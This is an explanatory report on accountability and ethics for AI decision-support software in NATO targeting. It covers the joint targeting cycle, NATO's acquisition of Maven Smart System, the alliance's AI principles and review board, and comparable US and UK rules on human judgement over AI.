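# Accountability and ethics of AI decision support in NATO targeting doctrine

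## What AI decision support is and how NATO decides on a strike

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to give people information, predictions or recommendations for military decisions, but does not itself apply force. Armed forces use these systems for supply, maintenance, wargames and targeting, which means choosing what to attack and how. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America, bought such a system in 2025 for its operational headquarters. NATO's targeting doctrine, which dates from 2021, makes commanders responsible for targeting. A commander may now approve a strike based on information that software has filtered and ranked, which raises the question of what that responsibility amounts to.

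### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sort the functions of decision support by what they give the user in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). The software can describe a situation by filtering intelligence and flagging what seems relevant, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend a target or course of action. One system may do some or all of these. Decision support is an old idea, and earlier versions ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Machine learning and large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of writing to process text) have revived the debate because they can combine many more sources of data.

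An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI; some classifications include landmines. Autonomous weapons are used only when forces carry out an attack, whereas decision support can be used at almost any stage of targeting, from the first list of candidate targets to the damage report.

The two kinds of system also cause harm differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile carrier will attack it unless something stops it. A decision support system that makes the same mistake shows the wrong label on a screen, which causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Designers of autonomous weapons therefore limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and they may give a supervisor a way to intervene. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun emphasise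 whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

The distinction between decision support and an autonomous weapon is not always clear in practice. The American Patriot air defence system can operate in either of two modes with the same equipment. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages that target independently. How a system is classified can therefore depend on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the command arrangements, as well as its built-in properties. The way people use a system can also make the distinction less clear. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a user who relies too heavily on the software may become a passive approver of its recommendations. Such a user still formally makes the decision, but it is hard to say how much of their own judgement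 it involves.

### The rules on a strike

The rules that apply to a NATO strike differ in who makes them and whom they bind. Treaties bind the states that have joined them. The central treaty for targeting is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which most NATO members have ratified but the United States has not. Customary law grows out of the consistent practice of states and binds them without a signature. Policies are political decisions by governments, such as the policy on protecting civilians that NATO's members agreed in 2016 and the six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI they agreed in 2021.

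Doctrine is agreed written guidance for commanders on how forces operate, but it is not law. The most important text here is NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021). Member states can record reservations to it, and the United States recorded ten. Rules of engagement are directives for a particular operation that set out when and against whom the military may use force. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, approves them.

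Targeting guidance may add restrictions to those in the law, but it may not relax them. A lawful strike can therefore still breach the rules of engagement.

The relevant law is international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most in targeting.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and never to aim at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. NATO lists ammunition depots among the things that will almost always be military targets. A suspected depot is a harder case, since the building may be an ordinary warehouse. Under the doctrine, if there is doubt whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, it is presumed not to be. The United States entered a reservation to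 that sentence in 2021, stating that customary law contains no such presumption and that such a presumption could require more certainty than combat permits. Two allies looking at the same uncertain output from the same software might therefore start from different legal defaults.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Because both are forecasts, the actual outcome does not settle whether the attacker broke the rule.

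Under the principle of precaution, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose a weapon and method that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military or if the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available. NATO expects attackers to rely on both the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained. The second requirement matters for anyone who accepts a software recommendation without checking it.

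People are responsible for the acts and duties that belong to them, and accountable when they must explain an act to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A commander may be responsible for a strike that nobody ever asks about. NATO places both responsibility and accountability "at all levels", including governments, and states that "Commanders are responsible for targeting." Accountability also needs evidence, so the doctrine makes it imperative to keep formal records of decisions and any advice given along the way, especially while staff develop a target and when the commander decides on it. That passage does not specify whether a software recommendation counts as advice.

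### The joint targeting cycle

NATO's joint targeting cycle has six phases, starting with the commander's objectives and ending with an assessment of the strike. Suppose, for example, that NATO is at war and its analysts suspect the enemy of storing missiles in a warehouse at the edge of a town. A joint task force, which puts land, sea and air forces under one commander, is running the operation.

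Phase 1 sets the commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance, before anyone considers an individual target such as a warehouse. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who heads NATO's operations, proposes target sets, which are broad groups of related targets, such as a missile force and everything that supplies it. The alliance's Military Committee endorses the sets and the North Atlantic Council approves them. The Council also authorises a permitted level of collateral damage for the operation. The task force commander puts all this into a targeting annex to the operation plan. The annex specifies who may validate targets and who may approve attacks. AI has little part in this phase so far. Blanchard and Bruun judge that using it to set higher-level aims is more an aspiration than a reality, though wargames that use AI may influence those aims indirectly.

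The warehouse enters the process in Phase 2, target development. Intelligence staff establish what it is, where exactly it is, what function it performs and why it matters to the enemy. They study it as part of a system that includes the launchers, crews and roads the missiles need, because a strike on the warehouse is worth little if the enemy can easily do without it. The intelligence staff then coordinate a quality check at least one command level above the task force. If the case for the target holds, the warehouse goes onto a list of candidates for the Target Validation Board. The task force commander or a delegate chairs this board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff.

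Target validation is the formal check that a proposed target fits the commander's objectives, complies with the law and the rules of engagement, and is supported by credible sources. Staff add a depot that passes to the joint target list, or to the restricted target list if special limits apply, such as no attack during working hours. If the building turned out to be a clinic, they would put it on the no-strike list. Neither validation nor the word "target" implies permission to attack, since NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement.

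Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that armed forces already use AI at this stage to nominate and prioritise targets. In the example, software could flag the warehouse in satellite images, link it to the movements of certain lorries and put it near the top of a list. The ranking affects which potential targets people see and focus on, so an analyst may never look at a building far down the list.

In Phase 3, capabilities analysis, planners work out which lawful actions could achieve the effect the commander wants. They match weapons to the building, or consider whether a cyber operation would work instead. Certified analysts use collateral damage estimation, a standard method for approximating the civilian harm a planned strike may cause. The phase ends with a draft list of targets in order of priority. Software can suggest munitions in this phase, and Blanchard and Bruun mention an American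 start-up that has advertised a chatbot for the purpose. They also report suggestions that AI could improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping the critical infrastructure around a target.

Phase 4 covers the commander's decision and the planning and assignment of forces. A coordination board reviews the draft target list, and the commander gives final approval. A commander who holds target engagement authority, the authority to approve an attack on a target, may delegate it further where the plan allows. The legal adviser, a military lawyer, advises on targets but does not decide. Even when the estimated harm falls within the level the Council has permitted, NATO requires the task force commander to judge whether it would be excessive for this particular depot. If the estimate exceeds the commander's authority, the request goes to a higher authority, if necessary the Supreme Allied Commander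 or the Council. Software can rank the depot against other targets or set out options side by side, but the commander must still judge whether the harm would be excessive. The doctrine treats even the established method of estimating harm as only an aid to that judgement.

In Phase 5, mission planning and force execution, the air, land and maritime commands turn the approved list into orders. An attack first requires positive identification, which means reasonable certainty, based on observation and analysis, that an object or person is a valid military objective. If new images show families sheltering in the warehouse, those in charge must reassess the attack and call it off if the harm would be excessive. Decision support can track movements around the site or show which aircraft are available. This is the only phase in which an autonomous weapon system would operate.

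Phase 6 is assessment. Staff examine the physical damage to the warehouse, whether it still functions as a depot, and whether the missile force as a whole is weaker. They also track civilian casualties. The commander then receives a recommendation to strike again or to take the depot off the list, and the results inform the next round of targeting. AI can help assess damage from images. But if the system that nominated the depot also supplies the evidence on the strike, it could repeat a mistake about what the building was.

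In real operations, staff rarely work through the phases in order. They go back to earlier ones and often work on several at once. Targeting is either deliberate or dynamic, depending on how much time they have. Deliberate targeting covers validated targets that staff already know about and plan to attack, either at a set time or on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff did not detect, locate or select in time for deliberate targeting, and it normally takes place within the current 24 hours of operations.

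A planned strike on the warehouse is deliberate targeting. If lorries unexpectedly start carrying missiles out of it at night, striking the convoy falls under dynamic targeting, and staff must finish any remaining target development and validation while the lorries are on the road. The same law applies, but staff have less time to check. Under the doctrine, commanders may have to accept a higher level of risk for targets that NATO classes as time-sensitive. These procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence.

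### Maven Smart System NATO

In the same doctrine, NATO acknowledged that it lacked some of the automated tools for the later stages of target development and relied on its members for them. The system it has since bought covers much more of the targeting cycle. On 25 March 2025, NATO's communications agency, NCIA, completed its purchase of Maven Smart System NATO from the American company Palantir Technologies. The purchase took six months after the requirement was outlined, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The customer is Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for NATO's operations and has its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium.

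The product grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. Google was the first contractor but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. In 2024, Palantir won a five-year, $480 million US Army contract for the Maven Smart System, and the contract's ceiling has since risen to almost $1.3 billion.

Maven brings data from separate command systems into one place and lets staff apply AI models to it. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, quotes Allied Command Operations as saying that older systems and third-party applications can supply Maven with data. NCIA says its uses include targeting, intelligence fusion, planning and speeding up decisions. The platform can run models from different suppliers, including the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, according to *NATO Maven Smart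 System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. Staff also build their own applications on it.

In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, chief of AI in Task Force Maven, the small team at SHAPE behind the rollout, described moving data out of NATO's existing joint targeting system and combining it with data from intelligence and operations-centre systems. If a member state supplies an image and marks it "not for targeting", a tag in the file can keep it out of targeting work. This improves accountability because the restriction no longer depends on somebody remembering it. But Lubecke also said that machines must exchange data directly and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping some agency.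 Lubecke was discussing how to exchange data fast enough to coordinate land forces, not how to approve strikes. Still, the remark is in some tension with a doctrine that gives each decision in the targeting cycle to a commander or a board.

NATO began by using Maven in exercises. In *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), published by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, the head of the task force, Colonel Arnel David, explained that the system was first used in an exercise in May 2025 and that the much larger Steadfast Duel later that year would be the command's first real test of it. By March 2026 the system was in place at SHAPE and at the joint force command in Brunssum in the Netherlands. The command in Norfolk, in the United States, was due to start integrating it in April or May, according to *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by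 end of May* (Rozouvan, 2026). Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, said, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

On 22 June 2026, Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. The system had met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, and the alliance's security board accredited it for the classified network, so staff may use it in missions as well as exercises. The milestone covers the software and its security, not how well people make targeting decisions with it. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre said the system still had to be implemented further across the subordinate headquarters. SIGNAL Media reported that Maven had more than 10,000 users at the time of its interview.

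The latest account, Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (30 November 2026), reports that everyone in Allied Command Operations can now use Maven, that all 32 member states have access, and that NATO expects to extend it to the rest of the organisation. Colonel David complained of a "frozen middle" of officers who would rather keep using PowerPoint than switch to Maven.

There is much less public evidence about real operations. In July 2026, BlackSeaNews' *НАТО включає штучний інтелект Palantir для моніторингу російських військ* relayed a report in The Times that NATO was introducing Maven for surveillance, to track Russian troop movements near its eastern flank. NATO's own announcements from 2025 and 2026 describe exercises and authorisations but mention no strike that the alliance planned with the system.

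Member states are also making their own choices. In late November 2026, Poland signed a national contract for Maven (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The contract runs for five years and costs $300 million (Warsaw Business Journal, 2026, *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir*). The Polish version will be called Saturn (Jones, 2026, *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool*).

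Other governments are moving away from Palantir. Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, that European defence ministries want to depend less on American technology. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of their findings, *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), Germany has drawn up a shortlist that excludes Palantir, France is developing a platform called Arcadia and aims to have a usable version by mid-2027, and the Netherlands, which already uses some Palantir products, plans to switch to European software within two years.

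## What NATO's own rules require

No single NATO document governs AI in targeting, so a headquarters has to draw its rules from several texts with different levels of authority. International and national law come first, followed within an operation by the rules of engagement and the targeting annex to the operation plan, which work as orders. The AI strategies of 2021 and 2024, which are political commitments, come next, followed by doctrine. The toolkits of a review board that NATO set up in 2022 come last, and member states may use or ignore them.

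NATO sets out its rules on AI in strategies that contain no targeting procedures, and its targeting doctrine never mentions AI.

### The six principles in a targeting headquarters

NATO defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. It commits NATO and its members to six Principles of Responsible Use for any AI application they develop or consider deploying, at every stage of its life. The principles are a baseline for member states, some of which already had their own, and do not change existing legal obligations. They cover every type of AI, so applying them to targeting requires interpretation. The warehouse that analysts suspect of holding missiles is again the example.

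Lawfulness means developing and using AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law and, where it applies, human rights law. This adds no new duty for users. If software puts a warehouse at the top of a list, staff must give it the same legal assessment as a building that an analyst found by hand. The reference to development matters more because it covers choices that engineers make long before an operation, such as whether the software checks its nominations against the no-strike list.

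Under the principle of explainability and traceability, applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The targeting doctrine partly clarifies what this requires. When a target comes up for validation, NATO expects intelligence staff to brief the person in charge on how accurate and credible the sources are. They can do that for the warehouse only if the software lets them trace its label back to particular images and lorry movements. If the software gave only a confidence score of 90%, the board would have no evidence to check. The word "appropriately" also leaves open who has to understand the system, and an engineer may understand a model that a commander cannot. The principle also includes "validation mechanisms", but these check the software, whereas target validation checks the individual target. Software that has passed all its tests can still nominate the wrong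 building.

To count as reliable, an AI application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and NATO or its members must test its safety, security and robustness within those uses for as long as it is in service. A model that did well at spotting missile launchers in open country would still need testing before it was used to judge what a warehouse in a town contains. This requirement is demanding for a platform such as Maven Smart System NATO, where staff run models from several suppliers and build their own applications, because each new application is arguably a new use case that needs its own tests.

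Governability requires allies to use AI for its intended functions, with "appropriate human-machine interaction", and to be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Deactivation works for a machine that acts, but the output of a decision support system can remain in use after the system is switched off. If staff discover on Tuesday that a model has been mistaking grain stores for depots, switching it off does not remove Monday's nominations from the target lists. The headquarters would have to recheck every target the model had influenced. To do that, it would need a record of where the nominations came from and people who can still do the work without the software.

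Bias mitigation requires "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in data sets and in the development and use of AI. Elsewhere in the strategy, NATO says it wants to minimise biases against individual traits such as gender and ethnicity. In targeting, the obvious danger is software that treats every man of fighting age near the warehouse as a combatant. Doctrine already offers some help, since a gender adviser contributes an analysis to target development (though the United States does not accept that the adviser must review targets before validation). But the traits NATO lists do not cover errors about objects. A model trained on images of one army's depots may misidentify another's, and few people would call that discrimination. It is also unclear whether bias in "use" includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

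NATO also promised to conduct "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. It did not undertake to publish them.

### "Clear human responsibility shall apply"

The remaining principle, responsibility and accountability, is one sentence long. Under it, Allies will develop and use AI "with appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". Neither a commander nor a government can therefore answer for a bad strike by blaming the software. The word "clear" also suggests that people should know before a strike who is responsible for it, rather than leaving investigators to work it out afterwards. The sentence leaves much else open.

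The principle does not specify which human is responsible. Suppose the warehouse turns out to have held flour. A company trained the model, an officer set the score above which it flags a building, an analyst accepted the flag, a board validated the target and a commander approved the attack. All of them could be responsible, because the principle covers development as well as use. A headquarters would comply if it named only the commander. It would apparently also comply if it divided responsibility among everyone in the chain, although each of them might then have relied on the others to check.

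The scope of that responsibility is just as uncertain. Any officer is familiar with being responsible for approving a strike, but much less so with being responsible for putting this warehouse before the board, for a ranking that kept a better target off the agenda, or for the earlier decision to trust the model at all. The phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" sets no minimum for any of these acts. A commander who reads the summary for thirty seconds and approves has exercised some judgement, and the principle does not help determine whether it was enough.

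Finally, accountability means answering to someone, and the principle does not specify whom. For soldiers, existing legal arrangements partly fill this gap. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), each national contingent remains subject to its own country's laws, and status of forces agreements, which set the legal position of troops abroad, typically cover criminal jurisdiction. It is harder to see how these arrangements would apply to a supplier's engineers.

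Such brevity is defensible because thirty governments had to agree on the sentence, and it applies to software for ordering spare parts as well as software for finding targets. The principles leave existing obligations in place, so more specific law and doctrine can supply the missing detail, but this defence holds only to the extent that the doctrine does so.

### What changed in 2024

NATO revised its AI strategy mainly because of generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, and allied leaders endorsed the revision at their Washington summit in July 2024. NATO considered it "vital" to use generative AI as soon as possible where applicable. The revised strategy distinguishes narrow AI, designed for specific tasks, from general models that can do many. It keeps the six principles unchanged, although generative AI strains at least one of them, reliability. That principle depends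 on well-defined uses, and general models are appealing because people can use them for tasks nobody defined in advance.

Most of the additions concern how to apply the principles. NATO wants more standards, assessment templates and review processes, and an alliance-wide system for testing AI that draws on centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups. These centres should be able to determine whether an application can be used safely and in line with the principles, under varying "technological, procedural and operational conditions". Including procedural conditions is useful for decision support because a model may perform well in technical tests and still do harm in a headquarters where the procedure gives an analyst no time to question its output.

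The revised strategy also includes a short list of issues that "merit NATO's attention", including accountability in human-machine teaming, the dwindling supply of training data, the energy that large models consume, and the technical and governance problems of using civilian products for military purposes. The last issue applies directly to Maven, since some of the models it can run come from commercial suppliers.

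NATO did not expand on the point about accountability, and none of the strategy's nine intended outcomes mentions it by name, though the promised standards could address it. Almost three years after declaring that clear human responsibility shall apply, the alliance still listed accountability as something it had to work on.

### The review board and its certification standard

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2022, is responsible for turning the principles into practice. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society and may be a lawyer, philosopher or computer scientist. In its summary of the board's establishment, NATO (2022) calls it a forum for Allies and the focal point of the alliance's efforts to govern AI responsibly. The summary lists no power to approve or reject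 a system or to investigate a targeting decision.

The board relies on toolkits and self-assessments. Leaders of NATO AI projects must periodically assess how well they follow the principles. This has some value because it makes a project team consider the questions and commit to answers. But a team with a deadline has a strong incentive to judge itself leniently, and the summary mentions no outside check on the team's answers.

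NATO planned a firmer instrument, a certification standard that its own bodies would have to comply with "once issued". Member states may adopt the board's products voluntarily. Under that wording, the standard would cover the Maven system at SHAPE, but not necessarily the one Poland has bought for itself. NATO also planned it as a process standard, which normally certifies the steps a team follows without requiring a particular result, such as a maximum error rate. A team could therefore follow every step correctly and still deliver a model that confuses civilian goods with weapons.

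NATO also requires the board not to put "unnecessary barriers" in the way of adopting AI quickly. This allows necessary barriers but places the burden of proof on whoever proposes them. Someone who wants a second, independent source for every nomination by software will have to show that the delay is necessary, while under the clause nobody has to show that going without the second source is safe. The board's other aims, which include quality controls and reducing risk, favor such safeguards, so the clause's effect depends heavily on how members weigh those aims against speed.

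NATO started work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and expected to finish it by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). There is no public sign that the alliance has issued it. In its July 2024 strategy, NATO still said it needed to develop a baseline recommendation of best practices for testing and certifying AI, which suggests that the standard was not yet in force. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the work but not its completion. An internal version may exist, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has certified Maven against the principles, as distinct from accrediting its security.

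The same overview lists no new AI policy for 2026 and presents the 2021 and 2024 strategies as current. The year's decisions dealt with communication networks, quantum technology, drones and industrial production. The Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025 is more relevant to AI. Under it, NATO aims to get new technological products into its members' forces within 24 months. The plan covers technology in general and is supposed to help governments "accept risk", by which NATO seems to mean the risk of buying something new. It does not amend the principles, but it sets a deadline for adoption, while the certification standard no longer has a public deadline.

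### What the doctrine assigns to commanders

Because no standard is publicly available, NATO's doctrine matters more. The *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* does not mention AI in any chapter, annex or definition, probably because of when it was written. The revision began with a questionnaire in February 2018, and NATO issued the text on 9 November 2021, only weeks after ministers endorsed its first AI strategy. The omission is therefore poor evidence that the alliance considered AI and decided it needed no special rules. The edition still appears to be current, since the British government's download page, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* (2017), offered nothing newer in early 2026.

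Under the doctrine, staff keep target folders in the NATO Joint Targeting System, a program for managing targets and target lists. The targeting annex to an operation plan must also specify the software versions for casualty estimates. In these passages, computers store information and calculate but do not propose targets.

The clauses on responsibility are more definite than the AI principle. Commanders are made responsible for targeting in a passage on legal advisers, where the immediate purpose is to separate the commander's role from the lawyer's. People at all levels are individually responsible for obeying the law of armed conflict. The air, land and maritime commanders must make sure that any target they pass down has been validated and approved, but NATO notes that this "does not relieve lower echelon commanders of their responsibilities under international law". This is about the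 closest the doctrine comes to a rule on AI, because if validation by a commander's board does not excuse the people further down, a recommendation from software can hardly do so.

The task force commander also designates the "authorities, responsibilities, and accountabilities" of the staff who manage targeting, and must maintain the integrity of the database. A commander could use these powers to appoint an officer who answers for the software's settings and errors, but the doctrine does not require this.

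NATO's general doctrine for operations ranks above the targeting doctrine and is newer. It dates from August 2025, a few months after NATO bought Maven. In it, NATO describes command as "an intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that involves personal responsibility and accountability. A commander is an individual with a mandate from the alliance, whose authority rests partly on personal credibility and demonstrated competence. Control includes keeping an operation on course, and a staff often does this work under the commander's guidelines. AI decision support fits most easily under control, since it can help a staff prepare decisions but cannot, on this definition, command. The definition would exclude a headquarters that handed its decisions to a machine. It is less helpful in the more likely case, where a human commander makes every decision but software has selected nearly everything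 the commander sees.

### Whether doctrine needs to mention AI

The case for leaving the doctrine unchanged is that its duties apply to people and decisions, whatever tools they use. Validation requires accurate and credible sources, and positive identification requires reasonable certainty. These requirements apply whether an error comes from an informer, a blurred photograph or a neural network. Doctrine also changes slowly, so provisions about a specific technology can become outdated. The last revision took more than three and a half years, about twice the time the Allies now allow for adopting a new product, and a chapter on the AI of 2018 would have offered little guidance on language models. Another concern is legal, since special duties for AI might suggest that ordinary duties are weaker where the special ones do not apply.

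Collateral damage estimation seems to support this view, because it relies on computer models and the doctrine adopted it without a new theory of responsibility. But the example also weakens the case for saying nothing. Instead of relying on general principles, NATO specified a method for estimating damage, required certified analysts to apply it, and stated that the result is meant to "aid and not replace" the commander's judgement. Software that nominates or ranks targets has no equivalent method, certification requirement or statement, although it may have more influence than damage estimates on which buildings a force attacks.

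General rules about sources are also harder to apply to AI than they first appear. An analyst can ask how often an informer has been right, whereas a fused output may combine satellite images, intercepted signals and old reports. Two entries in a target folder that look independent may both have come through the same model. NATO notes that a commander may need data from several sensors or sources to reach the necessary confidence about a time-sensitive target, but the doctrine gives no method for counting sources once software has merged them. It also requires commanders to have training in the law of armed conflict, as appropriate, but does not require them to learn how a model fails.

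Technology-neutral doctrine already establishes that people are accountable for a strike, and a sentence about AI would add little to that. But the doctrine does not cover how those people should treat the software's output, which they need to know if their responsibility is to be more than formal. NATO could close much of this gap without waiting for a new edition of the doctrine. It already writes a targeting annex for each operation, with criteria for positive identification, archiving requirements and the method for estimating damage. The same annex could specify which models may nominate targets, how much evidence must come from outside the software, and who rechecks the lists when a model proves faulty. NATO does not publish these annexes, so outsiders cannot tell whether any headquarters has done this.

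## What the member states' rules require

A targeting annex lasts only as long as its operation, so longer-lasting AI rules that are more exact than NATO's six principles have to come from the member states. These states supply almost all of the forces and keep their own legal duties for what those forces do. National rules differ in the phrase they use for the human role, whether they cover decision support or only weapons, who must sign before a system enters service, and what happens if somebody does not comply. The United States and the United Kingdom have both published detailed texts. They differ most on decision support, which the main American rule largely leaves out and the British one names.

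### The American standard of human judgement

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It requires both kinds to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

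This duty applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon meets it if a commander could exercise judgement while using it, whether or not the commander does so. A separate clause requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The glossary defines technical terms such as "state transition matrix" but does not define appropriate levels of judgement. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, pointed out that the department had again left the term unexplained.

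The requirements around the phrase are firmer, because an inspector could establish a breach of any of them much more easily than a breach of the phrase itself. Testers must try a weapon against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for further input. Its screens must clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, and the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources. The military departments must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement.

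The US Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Before fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that the training and the interface allow appropriate judgement, that someone will watch for changes in how and where forces use the weapon, and that lawyers have completed their review. In effect, these officials decide what "appropriate" means for each weapon, and the directive does not require them to publish their reasoning.

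Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by intercepting incoming missiles and other objects do not need this senior review. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review for other weapons, but not the standard of human judgement.

If the reviewers refuse approval, the department is not allowed to develop or field the weapon. The directive sets no penalty for an officer who uses an approved weapon without appropriate judgement, so any penalty would have to come from military discipline or criminal law.

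### Software inside and outside a weapon

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which appears to include software such as Maven. If American forces bombed the warehouse that analysts suspect holds missiles, the directive would cover the guided bomb but probably not the software that put the warehouse on the target list.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon complicates this, because it includes weapons that identify potential targets, cue them to operators, prioritize selected targets and time the shot, provided that an operator still decides which targets to engage. Decision-support systems commonly do all of these except time the shot. The same ranking model could therefore be covered by the directive as part of a missile battery's fire control but not when it runs on a headquarters server. Whether it is covered depends on the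 meaning of "weapon system", which the department defines in a separate dictionary.

Even under a broad reading, ranking software would not need senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. It would, however, be subject to the duties on testing, interfaces, training and legal review. The department's wide notion of failure, which includes "faulty human-machine interaction" alongside coding errors and jamming, would also apply. Engineers would then have to treat the misreading of a ranking as a fault to design against, and could not simply blame the operator.

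The condition that an operator selects the targets can be met in form only. If software proposes forty warehouses and an officer accepts all of them without opening a file, the officer has formally selected each one. A weapon that then attacks them remains semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even though the software identified them. The definition allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of target. An officer who approved in advance every building above a certain score would probably have selected a class, and a weapon that acted on that approval without further input would be autonomous.

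### The 2020 principles and later policy

The five AI Ethical Principles that the US Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020 cover decision support because they apply to the department's AI capabilities in general. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's 2021 principles closely resemble them and also call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and explicit, well-defined uses.

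The American version is slightly more definite about who is responsible. Under it, the department's personnel exercise that judgement and care "while remaining responsible" for developing, deploying and using AI. Unlike NATO's sentence on clear human responsibility, this wording keeps responsibility inside the department, though it does not specify which officer holds it. An officer therefore could not pass responsibility to the company that trained the model.

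The five principles are harder to remove for weapons than for decision support. The US Department of Defense wrote them into the directive and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them, so removing them would mean amending the directive. For software outside a weapon, the principles depend on the 2020 memorandum and on the department's general AI policy, which a later secretary can replace. The directive also relies on a separate strategy for responsible AI, even for the definition of "robust AI", so withdrawing that strategy would weaken the weapons rule as well. Because the directive dates from January 2023, it does not show how much of this framework the department still applied to decision support in late 2026.

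### JSP 936 in the United Kingdom

The British rule is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers AI across the ministry, and its examples include object recognition in surveillance and decision support tools that develop courses of action or allocate tasks. Software that ranked suspected missile depots would be well within its scope. The publication excludes public search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools.

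JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Staff who use AI to produce a document or image must say so, which would presumably apply to a target folder containing a model's findings. But when AI gives an operator "advice", identifying alternative sources and their origins is only recommended, even though this step would help a validation board count its independent sources.

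The wording on the human role comes from an earlier policy, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which promises "meaningful human control" exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". Three months later, the government was asked how it would elaborate on the second phrase to give officers operational guidance on which weapons and practices were acceptable (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

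JSP 936 requires each project to set out, for every agreed context of use, where humans are involved and who is ultimately responsible and accountable. If the context changes, the team must examine both again. The document does not list acceptable systems, and its wording on human involvement remains vague, but a team that produced no such account would clearly have broken the rule.

Human involvement can come at stages other than the strike itself. The UK Ministry of Defence requires it throughout the life of a system. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, two scientists at the ministry's defence laboratory, takes the same wide view. This view is sensible because the people who choose the training data and set the thresholds shape every later recommendation. But a project could also use careful human work during design to justify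 less of it during targeting, and the phrase "context appropriate human involvement" does not specify how far that may go. *Human Oversight in AI-driven defence* (2025), from NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre for command and control, raises the same issue in discussing "at what positions" people need to intervene.

JSP 936 is considerably more specific about responsibility than NATO's principle. The ministry calls humans "unique moral agents" who remain responsible and accountable for lawful and ethical use, but says the operator is not solely responsible for a system's behaviour. Those who govern a project must identify the people responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data, and those people must agree to their responsibilities. If a model mistook a flour warehouse for a depot, an investigator could at least look up who was responsible for the training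 images of depots.

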